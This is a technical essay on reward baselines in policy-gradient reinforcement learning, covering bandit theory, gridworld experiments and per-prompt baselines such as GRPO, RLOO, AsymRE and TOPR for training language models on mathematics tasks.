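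Subtracting a constant from bounded rewards leaves them bounded, so the theorem covers every constant baseline, however low. For an ordinary softmax policy in a bandit, a positive average reward can therefore delay learning but cannot make the policy settle permanently on the wrong action. This contradicts Williams's expectation that a single two-action unit with positive rewards and no baseline could settle permanently on the worse action.

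The delay can be long enough to make this guarantee useless in practice. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 3 and a step size of 1, the chance of drawing only the worse action a million times in a row is about 0.5%. Adding 10 to both rewards raises that chance to about 55%. Both probabilities still approach zero as the number of draws grows.

Research on regret, the total expected reward that a learner loses by not always choosing the best action, gives a better measure of such delays. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a regret bound proportional to the logarithm of the number of draws divided by the step size. The bound requires a step size no larger than the order of

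Δmin² / (Δmax log n)

where n is the number of draws, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest differences between the best action's average reward and another's. If the smallest difference shrinks tenfold and the largest stays the same, the permitted step size shrinks a hundredfold.

Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing", but it may be hard to avoid. His earlier analysis, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), treats learning as a continuous process and includes a lower bound. He takes this bound as evidence that the squared dependence on the smallest difference cannot become linear. The paper also cites a 2025 result that regret can grow faster than logarithmically when the step size exceeds the difference between the best and second-best actions.

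*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes Lattimore's condition on the step size. Its threshold for logarithmic regret scales with one over the number of arms, which agrees with an earlier conjecture by Baudry and colleagues, though the best known condition may still change. Eventual convergence doesn't require a limit on the step size, but guaranteeing low regret does, because a few runs that stay stuck for a very long time can dominate the average loss even if every run eventually recovers.

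Simulations with the ordinary gradient show the same delays. In the three-armed bandit with a uniform initial policy and a step size of 0.5, some of Chung and colleagues' low-baseline runs failed to reach the best arm in the time available, while all runs with other baselines reached it. When the two inferior arms started with a probability of 48.7% each, a few runs failed even with the minimum-variance baseline.

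### What the gridworlds say about frequent rewards

Chung and colleagues tested whether committal behaviour also appears in tasks with many steps. They used gridworlds, simulated mazes in which an agent moves from square to square. The main one has four rooms on a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent starts in one corner room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contains a goal with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards are worth about 0.27, 0.54 and 0.87 from the start, so the farthest goal is still the best.

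Chung and colleagues trained the agent with the natural gradient and calculated the expected return of each action exactly to keep estimation errors out of the comparison. They again added equal positive and negative offsets to the minimum-variance baseline, this time separately in each state, and averaged 50 runs for each setting.

The lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner and often left it with a lower return. With an offset of −1, the return was 0 because the agent settled into behaviour that didn't reach any goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns and more varied behaviour, but the policies didn't fully converge to the best route.

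With the ordinary gradient, positive and negative offsets made little difference in the same four rooms. Chung and colleagues suggest that the offsets may have been too large. The effective rewards before the offset ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1, so an offset of −1 is at least ten times as large in magnitude as the rewards the agent needs to learn from. When they scaled the offsets to the effective rewards, the higher baselines produced more varied behaviour, but returns fell.

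Two other experiments with the ordinary gradient match the bandit results more closely. In the four rooms, REINFORCE with low constant baselines tended to get stuck on inferior policies. In a smaller 5-by-5 grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, higher baselines made the agent more likely to learn the route to the far goal. With negative baselines the agent learned faster, but some runs stayed with an inferior policy. Chung and colleagues caution that a high enough baseline also hurts performance by increasing the variance.

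These experiments provide only limited support for the claim that dense rewards crowd out sparse ones. The goals in the four rooms differ in value and distance, and an untrained agent may find the near ones more often, but all of them are sparse because the agent receives nothing until it reaches one. The agent with an offset of −1 had the worst result, and it ended up with no reward at all rather than settling on a frequent one.

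The smaller grid comes closer to the claim, because a nearby reward can keep the agent from learning to reach a larger one. But the near goal is both easier to find and quicker to reach, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of frequency. A direct test would give the agent a small reward on many steps and a larger one on few, then vary how often the small reward arrives while keeping each policy's expected return the same. The gridworlds support the more general conclusion that a low baseline can make an agent repeat its early behaviour, whether or not that behaviour earned any reward.

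## Which average to subtract: one constant, a value per state or a mean per prompt

A baseline near the policy's average reward limits committal behaviour, but the trainer has to estimate that average and decide what to average over. The options include all past rewards, the returns from one state, and a few responses to the same prompt. If the baseline is independent of the sampled action and the samples are on-policy, none of these options changes the expected gradient, but they leave different amounts of noise in finite samples. Some popular versions break this independence, and others interact badly with clipping or with the weight given to long responses.

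### A running mean of past rewards

The cheapest baseline is a single number that the trainer updates with each reward:

b ← b + (r − b)/t

Here t counts the rewards so far, so b is their average. Weaver and Tao added this running mean to an existing policy-gradient algorithm for continuing problems. They also proved that, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the constant baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate approaches the long-run average reward.

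In outline, the best constant differs from the average reward by (1 − γ) times a discounted sum of the expected differences between later rewards and that average. After enough steps, the expected reward hardly depends on the current state, so the later terms in the sum approach zero. Multiplying by 1 − γ then shrinks the remaining sum.

Weaver and Tao checked this on a three-state task, using constants between 0 and 1.4 times the average reward. The best constant was about 0.6 times the average with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average with a discount factor of 0.99.

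They also trained 100 controllers for a simulated gymnast swinging on a high bar. The reward at each step was the height of the gymnast's tip, from 0 to 4. With the running mean, all but a few controllers reached an average reward just over 1.2, matching the best hand-written controller. Without a baseline, controllers reached that level far less reliably. In the puck task, every reward is negative because it is minus the distance to the target. The running mean made learning more consistent there too, so the gap between the baseline and the average reward matters even when rewards aren't positive.

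Their algorithm updates the mean before subtracting it, so the baseline includes the current reward. In a task with one reward per action, this only multiplies the effective reward by 1 − 1/t, a factor that soon gets close to 1.

A more serious weakness is that the running mean lags behind the policy's current average reward. If the first 1,000 rewards average 1 and the policy then improves so that the next 1,000 average 2, the running mean ends at 1.5. The average effective reward is then +0.5, so most updates again reinforce whatever the policy does. Giving recent rewards more weight reduces the lag but makes the baseline noisier.

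### The minimum-variance baseline

The variance of the update is lowest when the baseline minimises the average of (r − b)²‖s‖², where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the score. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[r ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

For a softmax policy with two actions, each reward's weight is the probability of the other action. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 3, the weighted average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 3 = 2.96, far above the average reward of 1.04.

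Dayan derived this two-action rule in 1990, and it outperformed the average reward as a baseline in his experiments. Weaver and Tao point out that his result is consistent with their theorem, which concerns discount factors close to 1, whereas a single choice with an immediate reward corresponds to a discount factor of 0.

For a language model, the formula requires the gradient length for every response, which *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) calls impractical. The paper instead assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared length of a response's gradient then grows in proportion to its number of tokens, so the trainer can weight each reward by the response's token count. If a correct answer with reward 1 has 200 tokens and a wrong one with reward 0 has 800, the plain average reward is 0.5 and the weighted average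 is 0.2.

Other recent papers keep the lengths of the score vectors in the formula. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the formula separately for each prompt, and *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) estimates the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that when the responses come from an older policy, the best baseline also depends on the weights that correct for the difference between the two policies.

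Even the lowest variance doesn't guarantee good learning, as Chung and colleagues' three-armed bandit showed.

### Why easy and hard prompts need different baselines

Suppose a language model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard prompt 10% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the trainer samples both prompts equally often, the average reward is 0.5.

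| Prompt | Answer | Share of answers | Effective reward with a shared baseline of 0.5 | Effective reward with the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct | 90% | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Easy | Wrong | 10% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Hard | Correct | 10% | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Hard | Wrong | 90% | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With the shared baseline, the effective rewards average zero across the two prompts, but they average +0.4 on the easy prompt and −0.4 on the hard one. Most sampled answers to the easy prompt therefore still become more likely, and most sampled answers to the hard prompt become less likely. Subtracting each prompt's own mean removes both offsets. A rare success on the hard prompt then has an effective reward of +0.9, nine times that of a success on the easy prompt.

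The shared baseline doesn't bias the gradient, because the average score is zero for each prompt separately. The problem is that each update uses a finite sample. Eight answers to the easy prompt are all correct 43% of the time, and the shared baseline then reinforces all eight, even though their equal rewards give no reason to prefer one over another.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, measure this noise by the average squared effective reward, ignoring differences in the length of the score. It splits into two parts:

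E[(r − b)²] = Var[r] + (b − μ)²

where μ is the prompt's true average reward. For both prompts, Var[r] is 0.09. The shared baseline misses each prompt's mean by 0.4, which adds 0.16 and brings the total to 0.25. The prompt's own mean adds nothing.

However, ignoring the score can change the ranking. If the hard prompt had only one correct answer and one wrong answer, the minimum-variance baseline for a softmax policy would be 0.9, so a shared baseline of 0.5 would leave less variance than the prompt's mean of 0.1. A language model can usually answer a prompt in many ways, each with a small probability, so the length of the score should depend less on whether the answer is correct. This brings the minimum-variance baseline closer to the prompt's mean.

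The same limit applies to shifting the scores of a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a trainer can set the zero point by subtracting a constant from every score, namely the average score of a reference set of responses. But prompts that usually get high scores still have a positive average, and the constant becomes outdated as the policy improves.

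### A learned value for each state

A value function gives every state its own baseline. The trainer fits the critic, the second network that PPO uses, by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the observed return. The effective reward is then

return − V(state)

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so a per-state baseline can change within a response. If the model makes an error halfway through a solution, the expected reward falls, and a good critic lowers the baseline for the remaining tokens, whereas a mean per prompt stays the same throughout the response.

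The disadvantage is the second network, which Zeng and colleagues say adds training cost and engineering work and is more sensitive to settings. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the critic takes up memory and that, in these tasks, the reward arrives only at the end of a response. The critic must therefore learn from a single reward how promising every partial response was.

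A critic that predicts 0.5 for both the easy and the hard prompt is no better than a shared constant. If the trainer uses the critic only as a baseline, its errors add noise but no bias, whereas in PPO's usual advantage estimates they can also add bias.

### Means from other responses to the same prompt

Sampling several responses to each prompt gives the trainer an estimate of the prompt's average reward without a critic. For response i in a group of G, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline is

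bᵢ = (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

The responses are independent, so this baseline doesn't depend on response i, and the gradient estimate is unbiased.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which includes the response's own reward. This breaks the independence condition, but Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the effect is only a change of scale:

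rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose one response in a group of eight succeeds. The leave-one-out baseline gives the success an effective reward of +1 and each failure −0.143. The group mean gives +0.875 and −0.125. These are 7/8 as large, so a learning rate 8/7 as large produces the same update. Han and Hu therefore consider RLOO practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the number of responses varied between prompts, a single learning rate couldn't compensate, and the group mean would give less weight to prompts with fewer responses.

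The cost of both methods is generating several responses to every prompt. Zeng and colleagues report that even industrial training runs often use 16 or fewer, so the estimated mean can be far from the true one. A leave-one-out baseline from G responses has an average squared error of Var[r]/(G − 1), which adds to the noise:

| Baseline | Average squared effective reward, success rate of 10% or 90% | Average squared effective reward, success rate of 50% |
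|---|---|---|
| Shared constant of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompt's true mean | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out mean, 2 responses | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out mean, 4 responses | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out mean, 8 responses | 0.10 | 0.29 |

For the easy and hard prompts, even a group of two gives less noise than the shared constant. But for a prompt with a success rate of 50%, the shared constant happens to equal the true mean, so a group of two doubles the noise.

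Zeng and colleagues therefore combine the two averages:

b = (1 − λ) × prompt mean + λ × batch mean

Shrinkage subtracts a weighted average of the prompt's mean reward and the batch's mean reward. The prompt mean leaves out the current response and the batch mean leaves out the current prompt, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. For a large batch, the best weight λ on the batch mean is approximately v/(v + s), where v is the average squared error of the prompt means and s is the variance of the true means across prompts. The trainer estimates v and s from the other prompts in the batch. The batch mean gets more weight when the prompt means are noisy and less when the prompts differ widely.

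In a large batch with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and four responses per prompt, v is 0.03 and s is 0.16, so λ is about 0.16. Shrinkage then lowers the average squared effective reward only from 0.120 to 0.115. If every prompt had a success rate of 50%, λ would be close to 1 and the average would fall from 0.33 to about 0.25. Zeng and colleagues report better results than with RLOO on Qwen2.5 mathematics models, with 64 prompts per batch and four responses per prompt. Their method needs no extra responses and almost no extra computation.

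### Sign flips and the median

A noisy group mean can also reverse the sign of an effective reward. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a partly correct one 1 and a fully correct one 2, and the prompt's true average reward is 0.8. A partly correct answer should have an effective reward of +0.2. But if a group of four answers earns 0, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 1.25, so the partly correct answer gets −0.25 and becomes less likely.

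In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured how often this happens. He sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, used all 128 to set the reference sign of each effective reward, and recalculated the signs from random groups of two, four and eight. Disagreements were most common in groups of two and four. In a separate experiment, he reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training. Accuracy fell as the share of reversed signs rose, and reversing 5% lowered it by about 4%. This probably overstates the harm from natural flips, because random reversals can affect large effective rewards, while natural flips mostly affect rewards close to the mean, where the effective reward is small.

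Kim's remedy subtracts the median reward instead of the mean, because a single extreme reward moves the median less. The trainer samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number, and leaves the median response out of the update because its reward after the subtraction is zero. The method also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Qwen3 model improved most when few responses contributed to each update:

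| Responses in each update | GRPO | One extra response, mean baseline | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92% | 79.68% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 80.36% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 83.25% | 84.60% |

The middle column shows a control in which Kim sampled an extra response, kept the mean baseline and dropped the response with the smallest effective reward. Extra sampling alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. The comparison for two responses is less certain, because Kim lists four sampled responses for the MC-GRPO run in the main results but three in the control comparison. MC-GRPO also took about 16% longer than GRPO in that setting.

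The method suits rewards with several levels better than pass/fail rewards. A group mean of zeros and ones always lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting it can make an effective reward zero but can't reverse its sign. With pass/fail rewards, more than half of the rewards in an odd-sized group equal the median, so the median distance from it is zero. The published formula then divides by a small constant intended only to prevent division by zero, which makes any nonzero advantages extremely large.

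A response can also change the median of its own group, and no fixed factor corrects for this. With three responses, pass/fail rewards and no scaling, subtracting the median multiplies the expected gradient by 0.82 when the success rate is 10% and by 0.5 when it is 50%. Each prompt's expected update still points in the right direction, but the prompts are no longer weighted equally.

### Are group advantages biased on hard prompts?

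*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the group mean makes advantages too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. This appears to contradict the result that the leave-one-out mean is unbiased, since the two baselines give the same update apart from scale.

The title is broader than the theorem, which covers only groups that contain both successes and failures. For the hard prompt, all eight answers in a group fail 43% of the time. The group mean is then 0 and the policy doesn't change. A mixed group has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, above the true value of 0.1. Across all mixed groups, the mean averages 0.176, so advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. For the easy prompt, they are too high by the same amount.

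Including the groups in which every answer fails removes this error, because 0.57 × 0.176 + 0.43 × 0 = 0.1. The leave-one-out baseline gives the same result for successes and failures separately:

| Answer to the hard prompt | Average baseline in mixed groups | Average baseline in all groups | Average effective reward in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

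Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none at all when the whole group fails. These errors cancel exactly, so the expected gradient is correct. GRPO's group mean multiplies the effective rewards by 7/8, which doesn't change the expected gradient's direction.

Yang and colleagues focus on mixed groups because only those groups change the policy. But the average of the nonzero updates isn't the expected update. A trainer who discards groups with identical rewards and draws new prompts to replace them still updates the policy in the right direction on average, because the hard prompt passes this filter less often, which offsets its larger average update when it does pass. If the trainer instead kept sampling the same prompt until it produced a mixed group, the hard prompt would count 1.76 times as much as it should.

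Yang and colleagues' correction compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. It gives successes more weight and failures less on harder prompts, and does the opposite on easier ones. Adding it to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a small Llama model.

The 3.4% gain on hard problems, which they take as indirect evidence of the bias, may instead come from a different emphasis across prompts. With pass/fail rewards and on-policy samples, reweighting successes and failures can't change the direction of a prompt's expected update, only how much the prompt counts. Their weights make prompts far from the running success rate count more, whether those prompts are easy or hard. The gain is a useful result, but it doesn't show that the original gradient was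 wrong.

### Recommendations for language-model training

Recent work mostly subtracts a separate mean for each prompt but disagrees on details such as whether to divide by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues start from the leave-one-out mean and omit the division, following a large empirical study. Ge and colleagues found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

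The choice of weights for each response can undo some of the benefit of subtracting the mean. After the subtraction, the rewards in each group sum to zero, so if all the responses begin with the same words and have equal weight, their effects on the probability of those words cancel. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, and Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the effects then no longer cancel.

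Suppose a correct response of 100 tokens has an effective reward of +0.5 and a wrong response of 400 tokens has −0.5. If each reward is divided by the response's length, the net weight on each shared opening token is 0.5/100 − 0.5/400 = +0.00375, so the opening becomes more likely even though it led to one success and one failure. This statistical bias comes from the modified update rule, so a better estimate of the mean wouldn't remove it. Dr. GRPO avoids it by not dividing by length.

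Han and Hu's advice concerns responses from an older policy, or from generation software whose probabilities differ slightly from the training software's. If trainers clip the ratio that corrects for this difference, the score times the ratio generally no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to the rewards changes the expected update.

Han and Hu restore the cancellation by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which only requires subtracting the mean from one of them. One option is to subtract the group mean from the reward. The other, called score centering, subtracts the mean from the weighted score.

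When the trainer uses one ratio for the whole response, the group mean is enough and score centering adds no benefit. But that ratio is the product of all the token ratios and can span several orders of magnitude in long responses, so many trainers use a separate ratio for each token. If they clip these ratios, the group mean alone generally leaves a bias, and Han and Hu's analysis supports adding score centering. Clipping can make the average weighted score differ between partial responses, and the final reward also depends on how the response began, so subtracting a single mean per prompt can't cancel every term.

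## When a baseline other than the mean works better

Subtracting the group mean removes the learning signal when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward. When the data come from an older policy, training with this baseline can also end at the wrong policy. Researchers have therefore tried fixed baselines, baselines set below or above the mean, and rules that use only successes or only failures.

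### A fixed reference of 0.5

When rewards are pass/fail and each of the G responses to a prompt has a success rate of p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four responses, this is 12.5% at a success rate of 50% and 66% at 10% or 90%.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. In one run with four responses per prompt and the group mean as the baseline, 69.25% of 800 groups gave no signal because all four responses failed (54.75% of groups) or all four succeeded (14.5%).

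The proposed remedy, the sign advantage, is 2r − 1, which gives +1 to a correct response and −1 to a wrong one. This is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result, so every group changes the policy.

With the sign advantage, the average effective reward is −0.8 on hard prompts with a 10% success rate and +0.8 on easy prompts with a 90% success rate. These offsets are twice those left by a shared baseline of 0.5. The sign advantage therefore encourages exploration on hard prompts and commitment on easy ones. Commitment should become the dominant effect as the model improves and more prompts become easy.

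With on-policy samples, a baseline of 0.5 doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected gradient, so the sign advantage doesn't correct a statistical bias. Its benefit must come from finite samples or from differences in the size of the updates. Nie and colleagues prove that updates from groups in which every response fails raise, on average, the chance that at least one of G responses succeeds, because making failures less likely makes successes more likely. But this average effect is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, which usually approaches zero as the success rate does. On a prompt that the model almost never solves, each update can therefore be large and still be almost entirely noise.

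Nie and colleagues trained each model for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K and, as a check on transfer, on MATH-500:

| Test | Responses per prompt | Group mean | Sign advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8% (1 run) | 36.8% (1 run) |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% (3 runs) | 29.3% (3 runs) |

The untrained model scored 25.5% on GSM8K. With four responses, even the worst run with the sign advantage (64.6%) beat the best run with the group mean (30.6%). The results on MATH-500 are much weaker. With eight responses, the three runs with the sign advantage scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%.

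Nie and colleagues also tested a rule that gives each response in an all-fail group only −1/G. At a success rate of 25%, this rule's expected gradient is smaller than their group-mean method's, yet a model trained with it reached 45.9% on GSM8K. They conclude that getting some signal from every group matters more than the average size of the update.

The 45-point gap on GSM8K probably overstates the general advantage of a fixed baseline. Each update used four groups, and the run whose groups were logged had only about 246 informative groups. If the groups were independent, about 23% of that run's updates would have had no reward signal. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might close part of the gap. Their group-mean method also divides by the standard deviation, although they call it DrGRPO.

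Doubling the group size from four to eight responses raised the group-mean result by 53 points. For a prompt with a success rate of 10%, this doubling lowers the share of uninformative groups from 66% to 43%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole gain. The runs with eight responses also accumulated gradients over twice as many steps before each update and limited responses to 192 tokens instead of 256.

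The starting accuracy is also uncertain. The untrained model scored 25.5% when it always chose the most likely next token, but 81.4% when it sampled answers to 200 of the test questions. Sampling rarely triples a model's accuracy, so the lower score may partly reflect answers that were cut off or badly formatted. In the sampled test, the sign advantage scored only 7.9 points higher than the group mean (93.2% versus 85.3%), and only one model was trained with each method.

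On other models, the sign advantage raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 57.5% to 75.1% for Qwen3-8B, but left Qwen3.5-2B at 17.4%. These tests didn't include group-mean runs for comparison. Nie and colleagues didn't compare their method with DAPO, a GRPO variant that resamples to replace uninformative groups.

### Old data and a baseline below the mean

If a trainer uses data from an older policy without weighting the samples by the probability ratio, the baseline affects the expected update and can change the final policy. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and presents AsymRE, a method that applies the REINFORCE update to old samples with a baseline slightly below the old policy's average reward.

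For example, suppose an older policy gave a useless answer with a reward of 0 half the time, a passable answer with a reward of 1 in 45% of cases, and an excellent answer with a reward of 2 in 5%. Its average reward was 0.55. If a trainer keeps updating a softmax policy on this data, Arnal and colleagues' theorem gives these final policies:

| Baseline | Passable answer | Excellent answer | Average reward |
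|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 1.04 |
| 0.55 (the mean) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

With the mean as the baseline, each answer's preference changes by its frequency in the old data times its effective reward. The passable answer's preference rises by 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20, and the excellent answer's by 0.05 × 1.45 = 0.07. These amounts stay the same however much the policy changes, so the passable answer's lead grows without limit. The policy ends up favoring the frequent reward over the larger one even though the trainer has subtracted the mean. This is statistical bias, because the samples no longer come from the current policy.

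If the baseline is δ below the mean, the change in preference has an extra term:

frequency × effective reward − δ × current probability

The extra term slows an answer's rise as the answer becomes more common, so other answers keep more of the probability. If the trainer then collects new data from the final policy and repeats the training with a baseline of 0, the odds of the excellent answer against the passable one double each round. After four rounds, the policy gives the excellent answer 64% of the time.

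Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline below the old policy's average reward gives a final policy at least as good as the old one. A baseline equal to the average usually leaves the final policy with only one action. If the baseline is above the average, the final policy depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the old one.

In a test on a bandit with 100 arms, where the old policy's average reward was 0.54, a single round of training gave better results as the baseline approached that average from below. But over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less, because training had already eliminated some of the better arms. Very low baselines keep more arms but slow learning.

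Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on competition mathematics, collecting new responses only every 250 updates. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. With Llama, all seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline eventually collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. Baselines above the mean caused collapse sooner. AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, but Arnal and colleagues say this comparison needs further testing.

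*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) separately compared AsymRE with GRPO on old data and found mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics tests, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

Lowering the baseline by δ is the same as keeping the mean and adding δ to every effective reward. The added δ trains the model to imitate all the old responses, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore describe AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that pulls the model toward the older policy. In this off-policy setting, the extra reinforcement that causes committal behaviour in on-policy training helps keep the policy from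 collapsing.

### Why old failures do harm

With on-policy samples, penalising a wrong answer soon stops the model from producing it, and the penalties then stop too. When the trainer reuses an old batch, the answer stays in the data and keeps being penalised. If a wrong answer makes up 10% of the batch but the current policy's probability of giving it has fallen to 0.1%, the trainer penalises it 100 times as often as it would with on-policy samples.

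The penalties don't get smaller either. With a softmax policy, a penalty lowers the sampled answer's preference in proportion to 1 − π(a), which approaches 1 as the answer becomes rare. Pushing that preference toward minus infinity can improve the training objective without limit, and in a neural network this also damages other responses. Training on successes doesn't have this problem, because the signal fades as the policy comes to match the successful part of the data.

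*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows the damage in Llama 3 8B, trained on a fixed set of 16 generated solutions to each GSM8K training problem. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of training most of its solutions had no readable final answer. PPO avoided this, but the model stopped improving because clipping soon excluded most of the data.

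Their method, TOPR, reduces the weight of old failures individually. It gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of

min(π/μ, 1)

where π is the response's current probability and μ is its probability under the older policy. A failure that is now 100 times less likely therefore counts one-hundredth as much. TOPR kept improving in the experiment where uncorrected REINFORCE collapsed. Training only on the successes was stable too, but it gave substantially lower accuracy.

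Le Roux and colleagues found that the best baseline was above the mean when they reduced the weight of old failures. They gave successes a reward of +1 and failures −1, so before that reduction, a baseline of c gives each success a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of 1 + c. They varied c on two datasets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% successes and the other with 50%. On both, accuracy was highest when successes made up about 10–20% of the total weight.

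Subtracting the mean reward always gives successes and failures equal total weight, so giving successes 10–20% of the total weight requires a different baseline. In the dataset with 50% successes, the mean is 0, and the baseline must be between 0.6 and 0.8. In the dataset with 10% successes, the mean is −0.8, and a baseline of 0 gives successes 10% of the total weight.

This result doesn't contradict AsymRE. Arnal and colleagues lower the baseline because their method has no other protection against old failures. TOPR's weights already provide that protection, so the trainer can learn more from failures.

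As a model improves, more of its training data comes from problems it already solves well, which makes training inefficient. To counter this, Le Roux and colleagues kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with failures. After several rounds of training, the model scored 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% with ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on harder problems, where correct solutions were still scarce.

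### Learning from successes or failures alone

With on-policy data, a model can learn from its failures alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only their correct answers or only their wrong ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, these two methods correspond to baselines of 0 and 1 respectively, so they have the same expected gradient.

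For example, suppose a softmax policy gives correct answer A 40% of the time, a different correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answer C 50% of the time. The table shows how each preference changes:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Reward B | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Penalise C | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Average with successes only | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
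| Average with failures only | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

The averages are identical, but rewarding A makes B less likely even though B is also correct, so a run of As can make B very rare. Penalising C raises the preferences for both correct answers every time, but it raises A's more, so the two don't stay equally likely.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes alone improved pass@1, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Training on failures alone improved pass@k across the range up to k = 256, where it generally outperformed PPO and GRPO.

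The measured entropy fits this explanation. It fell quickly when the model trained on successes alone but stayed close to the original model's level when it trained on failures alone. On Qwen3-4B, training on failures alone gave 94.0% on the MATH test set with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on successes alone didn't improve this model and made it worse on two of the three test sets.

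The expected gradients are only approximately equal in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 prompts into smaller batches of 256, so the later updates used slightly old data. Even so, the large difference in entropy suggests that the mean reward isn't always the best baseline when a user can make many attempts at a problem.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a compromise that trains on both correct and wrong answers but gives the wrong ones more weight. *AGPO* (2026) writes this rule as an effective reward of λ for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Apart from scale, this is the same as using a baseline of 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.1, the baseline is 0.91, which is above the average reward until 91% of the model's answers are correct. Zhu and colleagues report better overall pass@k results with this rule than with PPO or GRPO.

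Penalising failures can hurt learning even in ordinary GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of correct responses sometimes barely rose, or even fell, during training. They attribute this to penalising every token in a wrong response equally, including tokens that also help produce correct responses.

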